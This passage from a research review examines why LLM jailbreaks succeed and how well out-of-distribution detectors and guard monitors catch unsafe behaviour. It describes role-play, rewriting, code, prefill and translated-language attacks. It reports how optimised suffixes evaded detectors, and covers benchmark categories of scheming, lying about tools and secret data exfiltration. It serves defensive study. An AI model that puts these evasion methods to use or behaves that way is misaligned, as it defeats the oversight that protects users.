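A conversation can also become unfamiliar by going on for a long time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, says that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaches its safeguards. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), Anthropic has also reported difficulty maintaining safety over a conversation.

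Safety training may have contained too few long conversations, but the companies' statements do not establish this. A long conversation also gives the model more chances to fail, just as repeated attempts help an attacker, so it would be more likely to contain at least one unsafe reply even if the safeguards never weakened.

As a conversation gets longer, the user's messages usually change too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that mental-health risk typically built up over several turns when simulated users talked to nine chatbots. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) measures how many turns pass before a model first oversteps a boundary, but its simulated patient applies growing pressure. A late failure in such a test may be due to what the patient has just said and have little to do with the conversation's length.

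*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. Every model receives the same scripted messages about everyday tasks, with five signs of distress either all in message 21 or spread over the conversation up to that point. The researchers judge the reply to message 21, when both versions are equally long, so a difference between them could not be due to length and would show that models miss scattered warnings.

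*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length itself by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to otherwise unchanged harmful agent tasks. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models train mostly on short sequences, which would make very long ones out-of-distribution, but they did not have the training data to check this.

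Even if that is right, out-of-distribution inputs did not affect refusal consistently. Grok also became unable to complete harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so the extra length impaired its general abilities and did not just weaken its safety training. Length can also make models refuse harmless questions. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's refusal rate on questions with a false premise rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000.

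Some of OpenAI's later work suggests that memory is part of the problem. OpenAI developed summaries that remind ChatGPT of safety-relevant context, and reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models working alone for long periods became worse at remembering instructions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. The training may have helped by improving the models' memory or by making long tasks more familiar, but OpenAI did not test these explanations separately.

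## What happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds?

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model either failed to recognise that the request was harmful or recognised the harm and complied anyway. Both failures can produce the same reply, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest out-of-distribution explanation predicts the first failure, in which the model treats the request as harmless because it looks unlike the harmful requests in safety training. If the model recognises the harm and still answers, that explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

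In this research, saying that a model "recognises" a harmful request means only that its activations carry a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, regardless of what the model understands.

### Computing a refusal direction

Most of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and averaged them for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

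r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

A real activation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless prompts produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference between them, r, is (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The position of any activation (a, b) along this direction is 0.6a + 0.8b. The harmful prompts are at 6.6 and 6.2, and the harmless ones are at 1.6 and 1.2. If a jailbreak changed a harmful prompt's activation to (3, 1), its position would fall to 2.6, much nearer to the harmless prompts.

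Changing the activations shows whether the direction affects behaviour. In the example, adding r to the harmless average turns it into the harmful average, since (1, 1) + (3, 4) = (4, 5). Removing the part of each activation that lies along r turns both averages into (0.16, −0.12).

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at each layer and token position, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

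The direction affects refusal, but the calculation does not show what the direction represents. Because the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both.

### The search for a common mechanism in 2024

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided the problem of unknown safety data by inventing a small artificial language. Each input combined a task with text to perform it on, as a request might combine "design" with "a cycle" or "a bomb". Neither part made an input unsafe by itself. The researchers trained a small model to perform the tasks, then to give an empty reply to unsafe combinations.

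One study modelled mismatched generalisation with task words that never occurred in the safety training but meant the same as words that did. These inputs were therefore out of distribution for the safety data. The study modelled competing objectives by combining a safe task with an unsafe one.

Safety training made a small change to the model's weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs and separated their activations from those of safe inputs, forming two clusters. The change had little effect on successful attacks, whose activations lay closer to the safe cluster. This happened both with attacks that used unfamiliar task words and with competing-objectives attacks, one of which had the highest success rate (97.2% with one training method). Having activations that resemble those of safe inputs is therefore not specific to unfamiliar inputs.

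Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in two Llama models. However, their experiments with an artificial language could not distinguish recognizing harm from refusing to answer, because the model learned to give every unsafe input the same empty reply. The model might have represented an attack near the safe cluster because it missed the harm, or only because it was about to answer.

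Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common mechanism in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a "jailbreak vector" for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference in activations between harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted one type's vector from a model's activations while it processed jailbreaks of many types that had succeeded before. On average, 0% to 14% still worked, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size.

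Subtracting even the vector from optimised gibberish suffixes stopped every jailbreak tested, on the three models for which the researchers computed it. Role play, style rules and gibberish therefore have something in common inside these models, although they look nothing alike. They may all weaken refusal, so that subtracting any of their vectors would push the model back towards refusing. The study left out Base64 and ROT13, so it is weak evidence about the inputs that seem most clearly out-of-distribution.

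Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks lower the model's harm signal. Effective jailbreaks usually did, but the ones that worked more often didn't consistently lower it more. On Qwen1.5, making the model play an "evil confidant" succeeded 97% of the time but lowered the signal relatively little. They took the harm signal from the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction, so it may have reflected refusal as well as harm. Averaging over the whole prompt instead gave similar but mostly weaker results.

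These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because later researchers found ways to measure harm and refusal separately. Others questioned whether a single direction was the right description.

### One direction or a closed boundary?

If refusal depends on one direction, a successful jailbreak should lower the activation's score along it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that this score drops markedly when models process jailbreak prompts. They then trained open models to refuse even when the refusal direction was randomly removed from some layers and tokens. Attack success rates fell by about 95% across six attacks. This is consistent with jailbreaks working by weakening that direction, but the training also taught the models to refuse after a harmful reply had begun, which could account for part of the improvement.

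Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, propose instead that the activations of ordinary harmful prompts lie inside a closed "safety boundary", and that a jailbreak succeeds by moving the activation outside it, though not necessarily towards the harmless prompts. In the example with two numbers, an activation of (8, 2) scores 6.4 along the refusal direction, the same as the average harmful prompt, but lies 5 units away from that average. The model should refuse this prompt if only the direction matters, but may not if the boundary matters. The boundary view is closer to the OOD explanation because it attributes jailbreaks to activations that are unlike those of ordinary harmful requests.

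Gao and colleagues argue that earlier researchers disagreed because they used too few prompts, typically about 100. They plotted Vicuna 7B's activations for 32,507 prompts, including seven kinds of jailbreak. In one earlier set-up with 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks had seemed to group with the harmless prompts. With 500 of each, they lay apart from both the harmless and the harmful prompts. Less than 40% of the jailbreak activations were inside the harmful region at any layer.

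They also pushed the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a push, the model resisted over 99% of the prompts. Resistance weakened as the push grew, and it dropped especially sharply over a certain range of distances. The single-direction account does not predict this result, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any chosen direction. But a large random push can disrupt a model in many ways. In Ball and colleagues' experiments, random vectors sometimes produced replies that broke off or no longer addressed the question.

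The plots also don't prove Gao and colleagues' conclusion that no straight line separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers, because flattening thousands of dimensions into two can make separate groups overlap. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) separated the two groups almost perfectly with a linear classifier in four small models, though Vicuna was not among them.

Refusal may well depend on several directions, which would explain why changing one direction can control refusal so effectively even though jailbreaks do not all lie along it. In small Qwen models, Kwon found that no single direction predicted very well whether the model would refuse. The best scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used the whole activation scored about 0.85. In another small model, however, one direction was sufficient.

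### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model sometimes answers a plain harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to find out what the model's activations represent. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that show where the user's turn ends. They chose these points because models refused much less often without the markers, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

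When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representation of that request resembled those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled those of answered harmless requests by the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The harm and refusal signals therefore have different directions. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

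Both signals might also concern harm, with the model's assessment changing before the end of the prompt. To test this, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Refusals can begin with "No", so the direction might have produced that word however the model assessed the request. The test with harmful requests is more informative. Adding the refusal direction in that test changed the model's answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". If the direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely, so it seems to promote the language of refusal instead.

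Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. On Qwen2, a classifier that used only the harm signal correctly flagged 75% of the requests that had got past refusal through persuasion. So in most of these cases, the model had not mistaken the request for a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests left its harm signal largely unchanged.

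*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harm direction may vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This could explain why a vector from one class of jailbreak counters so many other classes, if the feature they share is their effect on refusal.

Some forms of mismatched generalisation could leave the harm signal intact. A model might learn to recognise harm from the variety of text in pretraining, but learn to refuse only the forms of request that safety training covered. It would then recognise the harm in an unfamiliar request without refusing it. Ball and colleagues suggest this and competing objectives as two possible explanations for jailbreaks that work without much reducing the harm signal.

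### Three patterns in successful jailbreaks

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals while the model read the prompt and again during the first 32 tokens of its reply, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It covered three types of successful jailbreak: having the model play a character, having another language model rewrite the request until it works, and presenting the request as code.

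| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | High | Low | High |
| Repeated rewriting | Low | High | High |
| Code | Low | Low | Weak to moderate |

With role play, the model detects from the beginning that the request is harmful and complies anyway. That fits an explanation based on competing objectives better than one based on unfamiliar input.

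When a jailbreak works by repeatedly rewriting a request, the model initially fails to detect the harm. The rewritten requests need not be unusual, since the method works by changing the wording and framing, so this failure does not clearly support the simple OOD account. Some rewritten requests may also be milder than the originals, as with the related questions that Addepalli and colleagues generated, so a lower harm signal could be partly correct. However, the replies produce a strong harm signal, so the rewriting had not made the whole exchange harmless.

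The high refusal signal in these prompts is a problem for the single-direction account, because if that signal controls refusal, the attack should have failed. Chua and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but that is not what they found for this type of attack.

Code prompts fit the simple OOD account best, because their activations are close to those of harmless prompts on both measures. Even here, the cause may be that code hides the harmful meaning, not that safety training left code out. The paper is also inconsistent about the replies to code prompts. One passage places them in a region of their own, with moderate signals, while others group them with harmless replies.

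Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together on harmful prompts. On Llama, the success rate of repeated rewriting fell from 47% to 6%, but the success rate of the code attack fell only from 35% to 29%. They argue that their method can strengthen an existing harm signal but cannot create one, which would explain the small improvement on code. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples cut the success rate of rewriting to about 5%, so the result does not show that linking the two signals was necessary, though the ordinary training also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

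The three patterns also depend on which layer the researchers examined. Those in the table come from layer 27 of Llama, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. The two directions lie close together around layer 12, so researchers who examined only the middle layers could easily conclude that there was a single signal.

### When each explanation fits

Kwon studied an attack in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, this lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier that read the model's activations gave the harmful requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The attack could not have lowered these scores, because the model computes the activations before the reply begins, but they still show that the model answered requests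 it had represented as clearly harmful.

To find out why, Kwon blocked the model from using the supplied words while it wrote the early part of the reply. In a version of the model without safety training, this reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while an equally large intervention elsewhere left it at 64%. The supplied words therefore seem to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, not by disabling a safety mechanism. This directly supports the part of the competing-objectives explanation that concerns fluent continuation. Kwon's main experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, though a model with 14 billion also complied far more often under the attack.

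Translated requests provide some evidence for the other explanation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the prompts in English and 57% in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% and 83%.

A refusal direction computed from English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages. Removing it raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so the model could use this direction to refuse in Yoruba but often did not. Wang and colleagues found that models often did a poor job of separating harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English, and argue that this leaves the refusal signal too weak. The simple OOD account predicts this result for languages that safety training barely covered.

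Other accounts could also explain this result. A model that understands little Yoruba will separate harmful from harmless requests poorly, whatever its safety training contained. The researchers also used machine translation, which may have made the prompts harder to understand. Aziz and colleagues disagree about the cause, arguing that models represent the harm in low-resource languages but do not act on it.

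### How a model produces the harmful reply

A model that fails to refuse still has to write the harmful content. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that support writing harmful content but matter little for ordinary tasks. They set these weights to zero and tested the models under several kinds of jailbreak. The weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

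The altered models produced far less harmful content, and most of their general abilities changed little, but they followed instructions less well and refused more often. The extra refusals do not fully explain the drop in harmful content, because when the researchers also prevented a model from refusing, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Removing weights chosen for their role in one kind of harmful content, such as malware, also reduced unrelated kinds, such as hate speech.

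The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Recognising harm and writing harmful content therefore depend on largely different weights, which helps explain how a model could do both at once. The experiment does not show which jailbreaks work this way, and it identifies only a necessary part of the mechanism, since a model with only these weights could not function.

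Training seems to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues examined successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, from pretraining to the finished model. They could impair harmful replies independently of refusal only in versions from the start of preference training onward. Safety training therefore appears to change more than the model's willingness to refuse, but it leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place. This agrees with the theories of Wolf and colleagues and of Su and colleagues, which assume that training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it.

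### From open models to frontier systems

Researchers need access to a model's activations or weights to make these measurements, so all the evidence comes from open models. The refusal direction has the widest support, with evidence from 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence for the three patterns comes mainly from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, although Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families. The evidence for the safety boundary comes from a single older model, Vicuna 7B, which has weak defences against jailbreaks.

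Some results hold as models grow. The harm and refusal directions separate at a similar relative depth in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind harmful replies were easier to separate from other weights in larger models. It is therefore reasonable to expect that frontier models also have distinct signals for harm and refusal.

It is much less certain that a given type of jailbreak affects the same signal in a frontier model. The code attack succeeded 35% of the time on the smaller Llama model and 69% on the larger one. Chua and colleagues attribute such increases to larger models' better understanding of adversarial prompts. That understanding could also help a model recognise harm in code, in which case the attack might succeed because the model fails to act on the harm rather than because it fails to recognise it.

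Many frontier systems also differ from most of the models in these studies because they write out long reasoning before they reply. Researchers usually measure the decision to refuse at the end of the prompt, but in these systems it may form much later. The written reasoning offers some indirect evidence, as in Ren and colleagues' example, where o1-preview identified the harmful intent and answered anyway, but it may not match the activations. Chua and colleagues did not test closed models, and only a developer, or someone it gives access to, could measure the two signals directly in such a model.

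## Can a detector of unfamiliar inputs catch unsafe behaviour?

If unfamiliar inputs cause unsafe behaviour, a measure of how unfamiliar an input is should help predict when a model will fail. Developers cannot train a guard model on failures that nobody has thought of, but they could use such a measure to flag any conversation that looks unlike the training data. A program that does this is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Most rely either on how probable a text is or on the activations of a model that processes it.

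### Two measures of unfamiliarity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum over i of ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 1/2. The perplexity is then 2, as if the model had faced two equally likely choices every time. If one of the ten tokens had a probability of 1/2,048 instead, the perplexity would double to 4. In a text of 100 tokens, the same surprise would raise it only from 2 to about 2.14, so averaging can hide a short oddity in a long conversation.

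Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from a cloud of known activations, allowing for the shape of the cloud:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the known ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have averages of 0 and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3. The second point is more unusual because the second number is rarely that far from its average in known texts.

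This correction can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

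### A benchmark of unseen failures

The broadest test of these measures is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is certainly new to them. Even if researchers found one, developers would probably add it to the next training set, and the test would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models and kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They took prompts from HH-RLHF but not its preference labels, which Kumar and colleagues had found unreliable for teaching refusal. One language model wrote replies of varying harmfulness, and another scored them.

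Four of the seven kinds of unsafe behaviour involve a prompt or setting unlike the training data: jailbreaks, lying about tools that are missing or have failed, secretly using tools (for example, to send a user's data to a third party), and writing code with security holes. The other three are scheming (the assistant's written reasoning contains a hidden harmful plan), extreme flattery of the user, and attempts to control the user. These involve unfamiliar replies to familiar prompts.

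Feng and colleagues used a judge model to check samples of the guard models' training data for these failures. The judge found matches in less than 3% of cases for six kinds of failure and in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of the matches to the judge's mistakes. But the guard models also caught controlling replies more often than any other unseen failure, so these replies may have been more familiar to them than the rest.

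Every monitor gives each conversation a score and flags those above a threshold. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged. To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, they multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added it to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not tune it on the unseen failures.

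The table gives recall for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

| | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
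| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth test set. Either way, the detectors caught only a small part of what the guard model missed. They helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with tool deception or insecure code.

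Adding both detectors raised the published average by 5 to 8 points on five of the six models that Feng and colleagues tried. On the sixth, Gemma 2 27B, the gain was only 0.4 points, perhaps because its training settings did not suit its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times larger without them. Using five guard models together did not help, because they gave very similar scores and so missed the same cases.

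### Why the detectors miss some failures

Perplexity detects flattery well because a flattering reply contains many surprising tokens. But a lie about a tool may contain only a few, and averaging over a long conversation hides them.

Mahalanobis distance can miss a new kind of failure if the model's activations for it resemble those for familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues plotted activations from their largest Qwen guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance measure gave the largest relative gains for the kinds of failure furthest from this line. Conversations near the line scored as familiar, even though the researchers had kept those kinds of failure out of training.

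Li, Lu and colleagues had described the same problem in image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In larger classifiers, computing the distance from only the most useful features raised the AUC by over 10 points on average. But the most useful features differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another, so a developer could not choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the classifier would receive.

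The MOOD results also depended on which model supplied the activations. When Feng and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's last-token activations, the published average rose to 44.8%. The same measurement in the pretrained model, before it was trained to classify safety, gave 39.4%, hardly better than no detector. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the guard model learned about safe and unsafe conversations, and less from unfamiliarity in general.

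MOOD measures monitors' failures on unsafe replies that the researchers collected or generated beforehand, so its results cannot show what would make an assistant produce such replies. The guard model's drop from 90.8% to 31.3% may also have causes besides unfamiliarity, since a security hole in a few lines of code could be hard to recognise even in familiar input. Feng and colleagues also tried more varied training data, with mixed results.

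### When the unfamiliar input is harmless

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can flag safe conversations and miss unsafe ones, because unfamiliarity and danger are different properties. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless Swahili conversations to measure false alarms. The guard model flagged none of them, but adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The detector correctly identified these safe conversations as unlike its training data. Flattering and controlling replies were unsafe, but in the Qwen model their activations were fairly close to those of familiar conversations.

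Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance measure cut its false alarm rate to 7.6%, without reducing average recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. That check requires a judgement about safety, which the distance measure cannot provide. The updated detector may also be less likely to flag harmful requests in Swahili, which would leave the guard model to catch them. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it does not test this.

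*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. It finds that putting text in an unfamiliar structure, such as by wrapping it in a data format, mainly makes the detectors flag more harmless inputs.

Harmless prompts from ordinary users can also seem unfamiliar to a detector. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used four open models to test four detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. On real users' harmless prompts, one detector's false alarm rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. MOOD's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate also comes from safe conversations that resemble the training data, so its rate in real use could be considerably higher.

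Fixing a detector's failure on one kind of input can make it worse on others. The same detector compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and harmful examples. On Llama 3 8B, it caught only 0.2% of prompts from one suffix attack. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling that attack, it caught all of them, but its average recall on eleven other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral 7B, a similar replacement cut average recall on the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve recall on the suffix attack. The 20 Swahili examples caused no such loss in MOOD, but Feng and colleagues tested only one fix.

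### Attacks that do not look unusual

Perplexity detects strange suffixes well. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, it caught every prompt from the suffix attack on three of the four models in Tehabsim and colleagues' study. But averaged over all twelve attacks, it caught only 9% to 17% of prompts, because many of the attacks use fluent text. None of the internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% at the same false alarm rate.

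Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested perplexity as a detector on the hand-written attacks from Wei and colleagues' study. The AUC was 0.49 to 0.53 for attacks classed as competing objectives, about the same as guessing. It rose to about 0.68, which is still poor, for those classed as mismatched generalisation. This difference is consistent with unfamiliar text being involved mainly in mismatched generalisation.

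Ciphers are an exception to this pattern. They are a standard example of input that safety training did not cover, but perplexity separated one cipher attack from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.007 to 0.027, far worse than guessing. Nearly all the cipher prompts had lower perplexity than the harmless ones, so low perplexity is not evidence that safety training covered an input. Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the attack's fixed format and hand-written examples, which make the text easier to predict. A developer could flag unusually low perplexity instead, but that rule would miss gibberish suffixes.

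Chen and colleagues' own method measures the model's confidence as the highest probability it gives to any token at the start of its reply. They expected jailbreaks to confuse a model and so lower its confidence. Against an attack that evolves fluent text, confidence alone gave an AUC of 0.87 on Llama 2 7B but 0.16 on Vicuna 7B, which was usually more confident under attack. Putting a short, positive instruction before each prompt and rescaling the probabilities raised these figures to 0.96 and 0.80. The method can work, but the Vicuna result from confidence alone counts against the idea that jailbreaks generally succeed by making a model uncertain.

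The attacks that look most unusual are not necessarily the most dangerous. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models instead of detectors, reports unsafe replies to 35.7% of role-play and template attacks, compared with rates between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks and small alterations to the text. A detector of odd text would therefore help most against some of the less successful attacks. The tests of detectors also provide little evidence about which inputs a model would fail on, because the detectors had to recognise attacks whether or not they worked. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues describe their figures as detection of attack prompts, not as harmful outputs prevented.

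### Treating all unsafe use as out-of-distribution

Ganguly and colleagues presented T3 at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The system goes further than adding an OOD detector to a guard model: it learns what safe use looks like from safe examples alone and flags everything else. T3 uses three embedding models to compare a new text with about 40,000 safe instructions and conversations, and measures how closely the text fits among its nearest neighbours.

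A detector of unfamiliar inputs is appealing because it does not need to anticipate any particular attack. One such detector, T3, caught 95% of the examples in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, while falsely flagging only 2.0% of safe texts. It did much worse on harmful requests that read like ordinary questions. When set to catch 95% of the unsafe examples in BeaverTails and XSTest, two other safety test sets, it falsely flagged 78% to 88% of safe texts.

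This difference suggests that T3 may partly be recognising the type of text rather than harm. The harmful examples came from each test set, but the safe ones came from T3's own collection of instructions. A system that could only tell tweets from instructions would therefore do well on OffensEval, where the harmful examples are tweets. T3's steady results on harmful text in 14 languages have the same weakness, because its safe collection was in English. A detector that flagged every language other than English would also score well, and MOOD's Swahili test shows how serious a problem this could be for harmless users.

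Ganguly and colleagues also assume that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition because such prompts must depart from natural language. The related questions that Addepalli and colleagues generated and the conversations that Ren and colleagues planned are counterexamples because they are written in ordinary English. T3 did better on another benchmark, which uses harmless prompts that look harmful. It flagged 22% to 25% of these prompts, though the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged only 15%.

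### New jailbreaks and attackers who adapt

Jailbreaks change as developers block old ones and users share new ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. They used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate much of the attack traffic. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

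Retraining the detector every week solved this problem, even with its own earlier decisions as labels. Over the whole period it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as a version retrained on human labels, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly.

The retrained detector did much worse when attacks changed suddenly. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that were not in their dataset, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies. They also built a monitor that ignores how unusual a prompt looks. When a reply seems harmful, the monitor replaces the request inside the prompt with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. Testing a prompt's effect on a model therefore worked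 better on these two attacks than comparing the prompt with earlier jailbreaks, though it worked less well on jailbreaks that changed slowly.

Standard tests can overstate how well a detector works on new data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the activations of four models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In standard tests, where the training and test data both include examples from every dataset, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than in tests on a dataset left out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset, so the classifiers had partly learned which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it was malicious.

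An attacker who knows about a detector can search for inputs that evade it. When Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes against both Vicuna 7B and their confidence detector, the detector's AUC fell from about 0.8 to 0.48. Suffixes optimised on other models did not have this effect. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) succeeded in up to 53.4% of attacks against a detector whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

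Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that applies Mahalanobis distance to 15 measurements of the refusal direction, taken at several layers and tokens. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. They argue that the attacker now has two conflicting tasks, suppressing refusal and keeping the measurements close to those of a harmless prompt. But they designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and earlier researchers had evaded Mahalanobis detectors that used raw activations. MOOD's detector also applies Mahalanobis distance to raw activations, and Feng and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks not designed to evade it.

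## Does broader safety training remove the failures?

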